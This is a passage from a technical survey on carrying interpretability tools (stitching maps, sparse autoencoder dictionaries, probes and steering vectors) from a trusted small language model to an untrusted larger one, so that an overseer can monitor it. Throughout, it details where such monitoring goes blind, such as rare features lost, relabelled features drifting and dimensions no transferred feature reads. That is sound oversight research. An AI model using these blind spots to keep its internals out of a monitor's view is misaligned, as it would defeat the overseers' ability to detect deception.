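$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}={}&\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B\big)+\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A\big)\\&+\alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A\big)+\alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B\big)\end{aligned}$$

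MSE is the mean squared error. The top line penalises the difference between each map's output and the other model's activations, and the bottom line penalises the difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and chose 1, which weights all four terms equally.

The last term can never quite reach zero when B's activations have more dimensions than A's. A round trip from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 small and back, for example, passes 1,024 numbers through 768, so at least 256 dimensions are lost. A round trip that starts from A has no such bottleneck.

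### Other kinds of map

Bello and colleagues offer a picture of when an affine map should work. They suppose that models trained on similar data draw on one large common set of features, and that each model squeezes those features into its own smaller space with its own linear projection. If $c$ lists the strengths of the common features on a token, then

$$h_A=cS_A+b_A,\qquad h_B=cS_B+b_B$$

An exact down-map exists when $S_A=S_BP$ for some matrix $P$, which means B's projection keeps everything A's keeps. An exact up-map requires A's projection to keep everything B's keeps. Since B is the larger model, an exact down-map is more likely to exist.

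Other kinds of map make different assumptions:

| Map | What it assumes | What it needs | Can A's existing tools read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, by ridge regression | A's activations are a linear function of B's | Both models' activations on the same text | Yes |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | The models also agree on distances | The same, with less risk of overfitting | Yes |
| Relative representation | The models agree on angles | Both models' activations on a set of anchor examples | No, someone has to rebuild them |
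| Nonlinear autoencoder | A's activations are some function of B's | Paired activations, usually more of them | Yes, but a probe on A no longer becomes one direction in B |
| Unsupervised translation | The two clouds of activations have similar shapes | Activations on similar text, with no pairing | Yes, if the clouds line up correctly |

A *Procrustes* map can only rotate or reflect the space. For models with equally long activations, the best one is $Q=UV^{\top}$, where $USV^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $H_B^{\top}H_A$. The transpose of $Q$ is its exact inverse, and there is no penalty to tune. Because the map cannot stretch the space, it cannot correct the mismatch in the previous section's toy example, where A gave three times as much weight to language as to topic and B did the opposite. Still, Sadeghi and Becker found that rotations carried probes between real models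 about as well as ridge maps did in 10 of 12 cases.

Moschella and colleagues (2023) proposed *relative representations*, which avoid fitting a map at all. Both models process the same set of anchor examples $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and each activation is then described by its cosine similarity to the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(h(x),h(a_k))\big)$$

Rotating or rescaling a model's space does not change these numbers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, note that researchers have used this method to join networks without training a stitch. But the method fails on the toy example. With the French law passage and the English cheese passage as anchors, the French cheese passage becomes (0.95, 0.32) in A and (0.32, 0.95) in B. The method also produces coordinates that A's dictionary was never trained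 on.

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors between models. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer's team had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Bello and colleagues got affine maps to work, but they worked within a single model family and fitted the maps on general text. A nonlinear map can capture relationships that a linear one misses, but the more a map can compute, the less we can infer about B from its success. A large enough network could identify the passage's words from B's activation and then derive A's features from those words, even if B had nothing resembling those features.

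Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without paired text. They trained a translator to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's real ones, and to recover the original vector when translating there and back. Their vectors were embeddings, which summarise a whole passage, rather than activations at a single token. The method's success suggests that the embedding models arrange texts in similar ways. An overseer who can run both models has little need for this method, because they can easily pair activations by running both models on the same text.

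### Joining two half-networks

$R^2$ treats every part of an activation as equally important, including parts that the model hardly uses. An alternative is to put the translated activation into the target model and see whether the model still works. Balogh and Jelasity trace this method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who joined the lower half of one image network to the upper half of another through a small trainable layer. One advantage, according to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is that this comparison need not penalise differences such as rotation or scaling, which leave the information intact.

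Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) turned the method into a test of similarity. They froze both halves, trained only the stitch, and found that networks trained in different ways for the same task could be joined with little loss of accuracy. They took this to support the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. Hernandez and colleagues raised doubts about this interpretation in *Model Stitching* (2022), reporting that the method could often also join layers from very different depths, which should not be doing the same job.

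Chen and colleagues ran the test on three pairs of language models. They measured next-token loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The percentages compare each hybrid with the model that finishes the computation.

| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
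| B alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| A's activations sent into B | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| B's activations sent into A | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
| A to B and back to A | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.53 (under +1%) |
| B to A and back to B | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

In the Gemma pair, sending B's activations into A raises A's loss by only 8.3 percent, which shows that the map supplies most of what A's upper layers normally get from A's lower layers. It does not show that most of B's content survived the translation. Suppose B's activation encodes which rare cheese a French passage is about to name, while A's encodes only that some cheese is coming. A perfect down-map would reproduce A's activation exactly, so A's loss would not rise at all, but the name of the cheese would be lost. The measured losses give no sign that any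 of B's advantage carried over to the hybrid, since B alone predicts better than A alone but the hybrid predicts worse than either.

Sending B's activations into A's space and back is a more direct test, because B's upper layers then receive only what survived the round trip. In Gemma, this raises B's loss by 13 percent, from 2.36 to 2.66. Because the loss is logarithmic, the geometric mean of the probability B gives the correct token falls by about a quarter. B then predicts worse than A does on its own.

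The GPT-2 pair is more encouraging. B's loss is 2.81 after the round trip, but 3.08 when its upper layers start from A's own activations. Both cases use the same up-map, so the down-mapped activations apparently contain something useful that A's own activations lack. The last term of the training objective encourages this by rewarding maps that preserve B's content on the way through A's space. However, A's dictionary may not have entries for that content, because the down-map may have put it in directions that A hardly uses.

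The near-perfect round trips from A to B and back are weak evidence of anything, because a map into a larger space can nearly always be undone, regardless of how B uses that space. In the Gemma pair, A's activations come back almost unchanged, even though the loss is 39 percent above normal when B's upper layers run on the mapped activations.

### Can a stitch succeed for the wrong reasons?

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that a stitched network can perform very well even when its two halves carry entirely different information. They trained one image network to recognise plain coloured squares and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They then trained a stitch from the colour network into the digit network, using only coloured squares, with a different digit as the label for each colour. The stitched network classified 100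 percent of the squares correctly at every layer tested. The digit network alone gets 99 percent on real digits, so by the usual standard the two networks were compatible, even though none of the images given to the stitched network contained a digit.

Smith and colleagues then removed the first network. They generated ten random vectors, one per class, added noise to make thousands of examples of each, and stitched these into a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. When they stitched at the third block of layers or later, the hybrid scored 97 to 100 percent, while the network scores 76 percent on its own task. They think stitching succeeds in such cases mainly because the inputs form tight clusters. In a similar experiment with the digit network, accuracy fell as they made the clusters noisier. This makes sense because ten cluster centres in a space with many more than ten dimensions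 are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any ten places. For example, it can send red to wherever the digit network puts zeros.

Balogh and Jelasity had already put the blame on how researchers fit the stitch. With $A_{>}$ for the upper layers of the receiving network and $y$ for the correct label, the two main options are

$$\text{task loss matching: }\min_T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(A_{>}(T(h_B)),\,y\big)\big]\qquad\text{direct matching: }\min_T\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(h_B)-h_A\big\|$$

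Task loss matching accepts any activation that leads to the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether it rated each layer of a network as most similar to itself. It did so for 64 percent of layers in one type of image classifier and 24 percent in another, while direct matching did so for every layer. They attribute the failures to task loss matching producing activations that the receiving network never normally has but that happen to trigger the right output. Direct matching also rules out Smith and colleagues' most extreme results, because random vectors don't come from an input that could be run through the second network to get activations to match, and a digit network's own activations on coloured squares contain no digits to match.

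Athanasiadis and colleagues found that direct matching can also make networks that rely on different features look similar. They trained one classifier on small photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class, so that it learned to rely on the pixels, and another on ordinary photographs. When they tested both on photographs with the pixels added, every standard way of fitting a stitch, including direct matching, made the networks look highly similar in their deeper layers. Both networks end up representing a class such as "cat", even though one detects it from the pixels and the other from the animal.

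To fix this, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. They fit the stitch on these images, using the second network's responses to them as targets. If the second network represents the images as noise, the stitch learns the wrong targets and fails on real photographs. Under this test, the similarity between the pixel-trained and ordinary classifiers fell to chance, while the similarity between classifiers that differed only in their random seed held up better. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard for true similarity, and they tested only image classifiers. The method would also be harder to apply to text, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted gradually.

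Such a test reveals distinctions that the second network makes and the first does not. An overseer worries that the untrusted model, B, distinguishes cases that the trusted model, A, treats alike, so A would have to be the first network and B the second.

The maps between language models described earlier in this section all use direct matching, and the text is far too plentiful and varied for the trick with ten clusters to work. Chen and colleagues' down-map for GPT-2 has about a thousand coefficients for each number it outputs and is fitted to some 92 million examples, so it is unlikely to fit well across all that data by accident. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* also offers some theoretical support, deriving a limit on the error after stitching from how well the two representations align. However, that result shows that similar representations stitch well, while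 an overseer wants to infer similarity from a good stitch.

The problem with the pixels remains for individual features. Suppose B represents French by its vocabulary and A by its accented letters. The two almost always occur together in web text, so the down-map learns to turn B's vocabulary feature into A's accent feature. It goes wrong on French typed without accents, where the translated activation indicates accented letters that are not there. Testing the map on more web text would not reveal the mistake. The overseer would need text in which one property occurs without the other.

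A poor fit can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that when a stitch trained by gradient descent fails, nobody can tell whether no good linear map exists or training failed to find one. Ridge regression avoids this ambiguity because its formula directly gives the best solution for the chosen data and penalty.

### Rare features and average error

All the scores so far are averages over many tokens, so a rare feature hardly affects them. Suppose the total variance of A's activations is 1,000, and a feature for French legal citations has a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000. It contributes $10^2/10{,}000=0.01$ to the variance, so a map that misses it completely loses 0.00001 of $R^2$. Next-token loss is not much more sensitive. Even if missing the feature added 5 units of loss on every token where it appears, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

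Ridge regression makes the problem worse when there is little fitting data. If nothing else in B varies along the feature's direction, and the feature appears $N$ times with strength $s$, the penalty shrinks its coefficient to a fraction $Ns^2/(Ns^2+\lambda)$ of the unpenalised value. With $s=10$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$, a feature that appears about once in 12,800 examples keeps about 9 percent of its coefficient if the map is fitted on 12,800 examples. If the map is fitted on 92 million, the feature appears about 7,200 times and keeps 99.9 percent.

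Chen and colleagues' experiments with steering vectors suggest that such losses do occur. They mapped vectors for different languages from the larger Gemma model to the smaller one, using the same pair of layers for which the loss rose by only 8.3 percent. The transferred French vector made the smaller model answer in French 77 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the model's own vector. The transferred Hungarian vector worked 6 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the model's own, and the Latvian vector 0 percent, compared with 50 percent. Vectors generally transferred better for languages that were more common in OpenWebText. This evidence is indirect because steering is a different task from reading, but the matrix that did not preserve the Latvian direction also maps B's activations into A's space. Such a check also requires examples of the concept, so it cannot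 reveal the loss of a concept that the overseer has not thought to test.

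## How does a small model's dictionary carry over to a larger model?

The easiest case is moving a dictionary from a model to a fine-tuned version of it, which requires no map. Developers usually train a *base model* to predict text and then fine-tune it on conversations to produce a *chat model* that follows instructions. The two models' activations have the same length, and because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, the seventeenth number in one model's list of activations probably means much the same as the seventeenth in the other's. An overseer can therefore run the base model's dictionary unchanged on the chat model's activations. If a dictionary didn't work in this case, it would be unlikely to work on a different model.

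### From a base model to its chat version

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, using a middle layer of each and text from the Pile. They replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the chat model still predicted the next token. In Mistral-7B, the base SAE did almost exactly as well as the SAE trained on the chat model, though it used more features per token. Results were similar for a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters.

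For the third model, the first-generation Gemma 2B, the SAE trained on the base version did not work on the chat version. Kissane and colleagues point to the weights, which differ far more between the two versions than is usual after fine-tuning. So a shared ancestor does not guarantee that an SAE will transfer, although an overseer might be able to predict a failure by comparing the weights.

Even in the successful pairs, the SAEs could not reconstruct the other model's unusually large activations, which made up less than 1 percent of the total. In the chat version of Mistral, nearly all of these came from newlines and the marker that opens a text. Kissane and colleagues left them out of most of their measurements because the errors spread to later tokens. An overseer who does the same cannot read the model's activations at those positions. After further training on only 5 million tokens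 of the chat model's activations, the base SAE could reconstruct the large activations too, and it performed about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether its features were still as easy to interpret.

Some of the loss in such a transfer comes from the change of text rather than the change of model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. It measures *unexplained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's reconstruction misses. Switching from general text to conversations while keeping the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2 to 3 percent. Unexplained variance hardly rose in the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute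 to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

The text used to train a dictionary matters even when the model stays the same. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on a small Qwen chat model's activations on web text could not express its refusal direction, which controls whether it declines a request, as a combination of a few features. Training on chat data fixed this. An overseer whose dictionary for A was trained on web text may therefore find no refusal feature in B simply because the dictionary never had a good one.

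A model's dictionary also remains usable after other changes that move the activations only a little. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half the weights deleted. Unexplained variance rose from 0.011 to 0.024 when researchers took the activations into account in choosing which weights to delete, and to 0.077 when they considered only the size of the weights. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. An SAE trained on the base version worked as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

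### Good reconstruction, different features

A dictionary can reconstruct a new model's activations well even when its labels are out of date. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the activations of a base model and its chat version differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. The base model's SAE still captured much of what was new in the chat model, with a squared error only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. But of the SAE features active in at least one model on a given token, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both.

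Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*. In their view, fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in new contexts and creates few new features. They tested this on refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Then they picked the 64 dictionary features that rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's, and combined each set to approximate the refusal direction.

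| Where the 64 features came from | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combined direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | About 10 percent |
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | About 70 percent |

Only 5 features appeared in both sets. An overseer who had studied the base model and marked its "harmful request" features would have watched mostly the wrong ones in the chat model, even though the dictionary as a whole transferred well. The chat model's set was also incomplete, since a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unaccounted for. A label describes when a feature fires in A, and reconstruction scores do not show whether it fires in the same situations in B.

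### Folding the maps into the dictionary

A larger model's activations are too long for A's dictionary, so the overseer needs the stitches from the previous section. The procedure of Chen and colleagues is to translate B's activation down into A's space, run A's SAE on it, and translate the reconstruction back up. Written out in full, with the down-map innermost, this gives

$$\hat h_B=\Big(\sigma\big((h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow)W_e+b_e\big)W_d+b_d\Big)P_\uparrow+b_\uparrow$$

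Every step except $\sigma$ is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition, so the steps on either side of $\sigma$ can be multiplied out and collected:

$$\hat h_B=\sigma\big(h_B\underbrace{P_\downarrow W_e}_{W_e'}+\underbrace{b_\downarrow W_e+b_e}_{b_e'}\big)\underbrace{W_dP_\uparrow}_{W_d'}+\underbrace{b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow}_{b_d'}$$

This is an ordinary SAE for B. The overseer computes the four primed quantities once, then needs neither A nor the stitches to read B. Each feature keeps its number, so if feature 4,012 is labeled "text in French" in A's dictionary, feature 4,012 in the transferred dictionary gets the same label. To read B, the overseer needs only the encoder, $W_e'$ and $b_e'$. The overseer needs the up-map only to reconstruct B's activations or steer B.

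The trick fails if the SAE rescales each activation by its own size before encoding it, because that step is not affine. OpenAI's published SAEs for GPT-2 do this, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

For a small example, let A have two dimensions and B three, and let feature 1 in A stand for French:

$$P_\downarrow=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_\downarrow=(0,0),\qquad w_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1=-0.5$$

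Here $w_1$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_1$ is its bias, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose B's activation on some token is $(2,0,0)$. The down-map turns it into $(2,0)$, the product with $w_1$ is 2, and adding the bias gives a reading of 1.5. The collected form gives the same reading, $2-0.5=1.5$. Its new encoder direction is $P_\downarrow w_1$, or $(1,0,0)$ written as a row, so B's third number doesn't affect the reading.

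The down-map's offset also matters because it changes the threshold at which a feature fires. If $b_\downarrow$ were $(0.3,0)$, the new bias would be $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, and a French signal of 0.4 in B would make the feature fire when previously it would not. A map with the right directions but a slightly wrong offset can therefore make a feature fire too often or too rarely.

### The limit on what the dictionary can see

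Each encoder direction of the transferred dictionary is $P_\downarrow$ multiplied by one of A's encoder directions, which makes it a mixture of $P_\downarrow$'s columns. There are only as many columns as A has dimensions, $d_A$. So however many features the dictionary has, all their encoder directions lie in a subspace of B with at most $d_A$ dimensions:

$$\text{rank}(P_\downarrow W_e)\le d_A$$

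If B's activation changes by a vector $u$ with $uP_\downarrow=0$, every reading stays the same. Activations have 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, so the larger model has at least 1,280 independent directions to which no transferred feature responds. The decoder has the same limit, so the reconstruction can vary only within a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions.

Chen and colleagues give this as a partial explanation for the dictionary's mediocre performance on B. The effect of this limit depends on what B represents in the missing directions. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) encountered the limit in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, where they connected several models to a common 3,072-dimensional space using a pair of linear adapters for each model. Activations with 3,072 or fewer dimensions kept 97 to 99 percent of their variance when mapped into the space and back, while OLMo-2-7B's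 4,096-dimensional activations kept only 73 to 77 percent.

Those figures are close to what one would predict from the dimensions alone, because 3,072 is three quarters of 4,096 and Kim and colleagues had rescaled the activations so that all directions varied by roughly the same amount. Raw activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so a map fitted to them can lose low-variance directions that B uses and still score well.

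### How well the transferred dictionary performs

Chen and colleagues report that unexplained variance rises from 0.21 to 0.42 when the Gemma-2-2B dictionary is transferred to the 9B model without retraining. The appendix shows that 0.21 is the original dictionary's score on the 2B model. Neither score comes from a dictionary trained on the 9B model, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the transferred dictionary falls short of one.

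The same appendix reports how much the next-token loss rises when a reconstruction replaces the real activations. A useful comparison is the rise from translating B's activations down and back up without a dictionary, which can be calculated from the losses in the previous section.

| | Pythia 70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma-2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, A's SAE on A | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
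| Unexplained variance, transferred SAE on B | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Added loss, A's SAE on A | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Added loss, B's activations down and back up, no SAE | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Added loss, transferred SAE on B | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In the Gemma pair, the dictionary alone and the maps alone increase the loss by a total of 0.80, close to the 0.85 increase when they are used together. In the GPT-2 pair, the separate increases total only 0.12, but the transferred SAE, which combines the two, increases the loss by 0.96. The increases need not add up exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the maps and the dictionary each work reasonably well alone and badly together. A's dictionary may have no entries for the extra content that the down-map preserves, so that content is lost before the up-map can recover it. Or the dictionary's errors may be harmless in A, but the up-map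 may send them along directions that B's upper layers are sensitive to. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In one respect, the table understates how well a transferred dictionary works for an overseer who only wants to read B. If B represents everything A does plus an equal amount of other information, the dictionary could read all of A's features in B perfectly and still leave half of B's variance unexplained. Testing the accuracy of the readings requires checking features one at a time.

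### Structural features and semantic features

To compare single features, Chen and colleagues used a measure called *attribution correlation*. For each token $t$, they multiplied the strength of feature $i$ by $v_{i,t+1}$, the weight that the feature's decoder direction gives to the token that actually comes next. They did this for the original feature in A and for the transferred feature in B, and correlated the two series:

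$$\text{corr}_t\big(f_i(h_A^t)\,v_{i,t+1},\;\;f_i'(h_B^t)\,v_{i,t+1}'\big)$$

A high score requires the feature to fire on the same tokens in both models and to favour the same continuations.

They then sorted A's features into *structural* and *semantic* ones. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in a large set five times, telling it to keep the grammar and punctuation but change the topic entirely. A sentence about buying three kinds of fruit might become one about fostering three kinds of pet. They counted a feature as structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, as one for the last comma in a list would, and as semantic if it fired on only some versions, as one for food would.

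In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features transferred very well, many hardly at all, and relatively few fell in between. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a somewhat similar pattern. Chen and colleagues think the difference is partly because structural features fire more often and so count for more in the map's average error. They also suggest that a larger model may use its additional dimensions mainly for increasingly specific semantic features, while its handling of grammar stays much the same.

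The sorting is rough. The rewritten sentences keep words such as "but", so a feature that fires only on "but" counts as structural. The sorting also put a feature for words ending in "-bility" among the semantic ones. The measure is purely correlational.

Still, the result matters a lot for oversight, because nearly all the concepts an overseer cares about, such as deception or a particular weapon, are semantic. For these, a dictionary's average score is a poor guide to whether a given feature transferred. Attribution correlation needs no labels, so an overseer can run both models on the same text, compute the score for every feature, and set aside the ones that failed. However, a concept that fails to transfer because it is rare may also be too rare to test.

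Chen and colleagues also checked whether a few features kept their function after transfer. Two features in GPT-2 small appear to regulate how confident the model is rather than which token it predicts, and both kept their characteristic properties. Another feature switches off an attention head in a later layer. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it also switched off a head there, but it made a different head more active. Studying GPT-2 small could not have revealed this additional effect.

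### Other families and larger models

Chen and colleagues worked only with pairs of models from the same family, which shared a tokenizer and training data, and their largest model had 9 billion parameters. Later work has had more success with transfer between families than to larger models.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, started from a labelled dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and looked for its concepts in models from other families, including Ministral-8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Because the models use different tokenizers, they kept only the highest value that each neuron or feature reached in a passage, and fitted a map between the two sets of values on 500,000 passages. Of the five kinds of map they tried, a rotation worked best. When they looked up the dictionary's chess feature, the best match in one layer of Llama was a neuron that fired on annotated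 chess games. A search for dreams found one neuron that fired on a remark about how real dreams feel and another that fired on text about a passenger dozing off on a plane.

With this method, an overseer can find where in B to look for chess. Because the method discards the position of each token, it gives weaker evidence that A's dictionary can be used to read B's activations token by token. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tried a similar linear alignment for token-by-token reading. They started with a labelled dictionary trained on several models of about a billion parameters from different families, then attached a new model to it while keeping the dictionary fixed. The table shows the variance each method explained, as a share of the variance explained by an SAE trained only on the new model.

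| How Ognev and colleagues attached the new model | Gemma-3, about 1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear alignment | 69% | 67% |
| New decoder only | 80% | 88% |
| New encoder and decoder, trained on the new model | 98% | 97% |

A plain linear map lost almost a third of the achievable quality, and training a separate encoder and decoder for the new model recovered nearly all of it. The new model could use the same list of features, but it needed its own directions for them. Ognev and colleagues have not tested larger models, and they trained only on English text.

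Kim and colleagues tested larger models. They trained one SAE in their common space using four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then connected OLMo-2-7B by fitting only its adapters. On the same text, about 24 of OLMo's 32 strongest features matched those of any other model. This agreement was as good as that among the four models used to train the dictionary, even though OLMo lost a quarter of its variance in the smaller space. They also connected ten more models, the largest with 14.8 billion parameters. For these, they tested whether matching texts and behaviours landed in the same places, which is encouraging but does not test the dictionary.

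Kim and colleagues also screened their models before starting. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to a Llama model and measured how often a translated activation identified the matching text among 4,096 options. Every candidate scored either above 90 percent or below 5 percent, and they kept only the high scorers. The good results therefore apply to models already known to be compatible. An overseer cannot choose B, and if B falls in the lower group, a linear map will not carry A's dictionary across. The test takes little compute and needs no labels, so the overseer would find this out early.

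### What retraining changes

The transferred dictionary is mediocre as it stands, but it can be trained further on B's activations. When Chen and colleagues did this with the Pythia pair, they needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to reach about 90 percent explained variance than when they started from random weights. The stitch itself took only about 1 percent as much computation as a full SAE training run. The comparison assumes that the overseer already has A's dictionary and has stored B's activations, so it leaves out the computation needed to run B.

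For small dictionaries, the stitch can take as much compute as the transfer saves. The curves that Chen and colleagues fitted to their results are also flatter for the transferred start, in both the Pythia and the GPT-2 pair, so its advantage shrinks as training continues. The new dictionary also keeps A's *dead features*, the entries that never fire, and ends up with more of them than a dictionary trained from scratch. Kissane and colleagues needed less than 1 percent of the usual training data to adapt a base model's dictionary to its chat version, which shows that those two models are much more alike than a small model and a large one.

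Retraining makes the dictionary better at describing B, but it weakens the claim that the dictionary is still A's. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but it doesn't reward feature 1 for continuing to mean French. Chen and colleagues found that features turned less during training when they started from the transferred dictionary than from random directions, so many probably keep some of their old meaning. But even a small turn can change what a feature responds to. In the worked example, suppose retraining moves the French feature's encoder direction from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0.9,0,0.44)$. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the feature now also fires on an activation of $(0,0,2)$, which the original dictionary could not detect. Once training can adjust every entry of the encoder, the limit on dimensions no longer applies, which lets the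 dictionary improve but also lets features take on meanings that A never had.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on identical activations differ, which suggests that only the starting point keeps the features matched to their labels. B's activations alone do not determine what feature 4,012 should stand for. If A used a feature that B does not, training can change what the feature represents while the overseer's file still lists it as "French". Chen and colleagues measured how far the directions turned, but they did not test whether the old labels still predicted when the features would fire.

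A larger model's dictionary can be trained directly to preserve the labels. When Ognev and colleagues attached a new model, they trained its encoder and decoder using the features that the original models selected on the same text. For six features they examined closely, the strengths in the newly attached models correlated with those in the original models at 0.64 to 0.99. This training protects the labels better than a good starting point does, but it only enforces agreement on the training text.

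The unmodified transfer also depends on B, since fitting the stitch requires B's activations. But the same stitch has to work for every feature, whereas retraining can adjust each feature separately. The down-map from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 small has fewer than 800,000 coefficients, while the encoder of a 32,768-feature dictionary for GPT-2 medium has more than 33 million. The retrained dictionary is best regarded as a dictionary of B whose labels are well-informed guesses. Checking those labels is still much less work than labelling from scratch, because an overseer can run A and B on the same text and keep a label wherever A's original feature and B's retrained one fire on the same tokens.

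## Do detectors built on one model work on another?

An overseer worried about a single property, such as whether B is lying, can carry over one of A's probes instead of a whole dictionary. The probe is also easier to evaluate, because anyone with labelled examples can compare it with a probe trained directly on B. Researchers have tested steering vectors in the same way. These are less useful for monitoring, but they show whether a direction found in A also affects what B does.

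### Reading and steering need different maps

As the first section showed, translating B's activation down and applying A's probe $w$ is the same as applying the probe $P_\downarrow w$ directly to B's activation and adding the constant $b_\downarrow w$. The constant doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect the alarm threshold.

Steering vectors follow a different rule. To find the equivalent in B of A's steering vector $d$, map A's activation up with and without $d$ and take the difference:

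$$\big[(h_A+d)P_\uparrow+b_\uparrow\big]-\big[h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow\big]=d\,P_\uparrow$$

Both rules appear in the work of Chen and colleagues. They are easy to confuse because transferring a probe from A to B uses the map from B to A.

Suppose A stores how French a passage is, $f$, and a score for its topic, $t$, as $(f, t)$, while B stores them as $(0.1f, 10t)$. The down-map multiplies B's first number by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the up-map multiplies A's numbers by 0.1 and 10. A's French probe has weights 1 and 0.1, so it computes $f+0.1t$. The correct rule gives B's probe the weights 10 and 0.01, which produce the same score, $10\times0.1f+0.01\times10t=f+0.1t$. Mapping the probe up as if it were a steering vector gives the weights 0.1 and 1, and the score becomes $0.01f+10t$, which detects topic instead of French.

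The two rules agree when $P_\downarrow$ is the transpose of $P_\uparrow$, as it is for a rotation. With ridge maps between real models, the wrong rule can fail badly. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry four probes into Gemma-3-12B, three kept 17 percent or less of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, and the fourth did slightly worse than chance. The correct rule preserved 86 to 91 percent. When they used the probe rule to carry truthfulness steering vectors out of Gemma, the vectors pushed the other two models slightly the wrong way.

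### How much survives between model families

Sadeghi and Becker used three models of similar size from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used each model as both source and target, which gives six ordered pairs. They fitted the maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences, so the maps contained no information about which texts were true or false, or positive or negative.

The researchers applied the truthfulness probes to true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sentiment probes to Yelp reviews. They measured steering by how much a vector raised the likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one, or of positive words relative to negative ones. They set the strength of each vector so that all of them disturbed the target model's predictions on neutral text equally. A third concept, "unknown", covered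 trivia questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts.

| Concept | Carried probe: share of the target's own above-chance AUROC | Carried steering vector: share of the target's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment together, the probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. The comparison flatters the probes, however, because AUROC cannot rise above 1. Near that ceiling, two classes can move a good deal closer together before the AUROC falls much. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also converted each AUROC into the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations:

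$$d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

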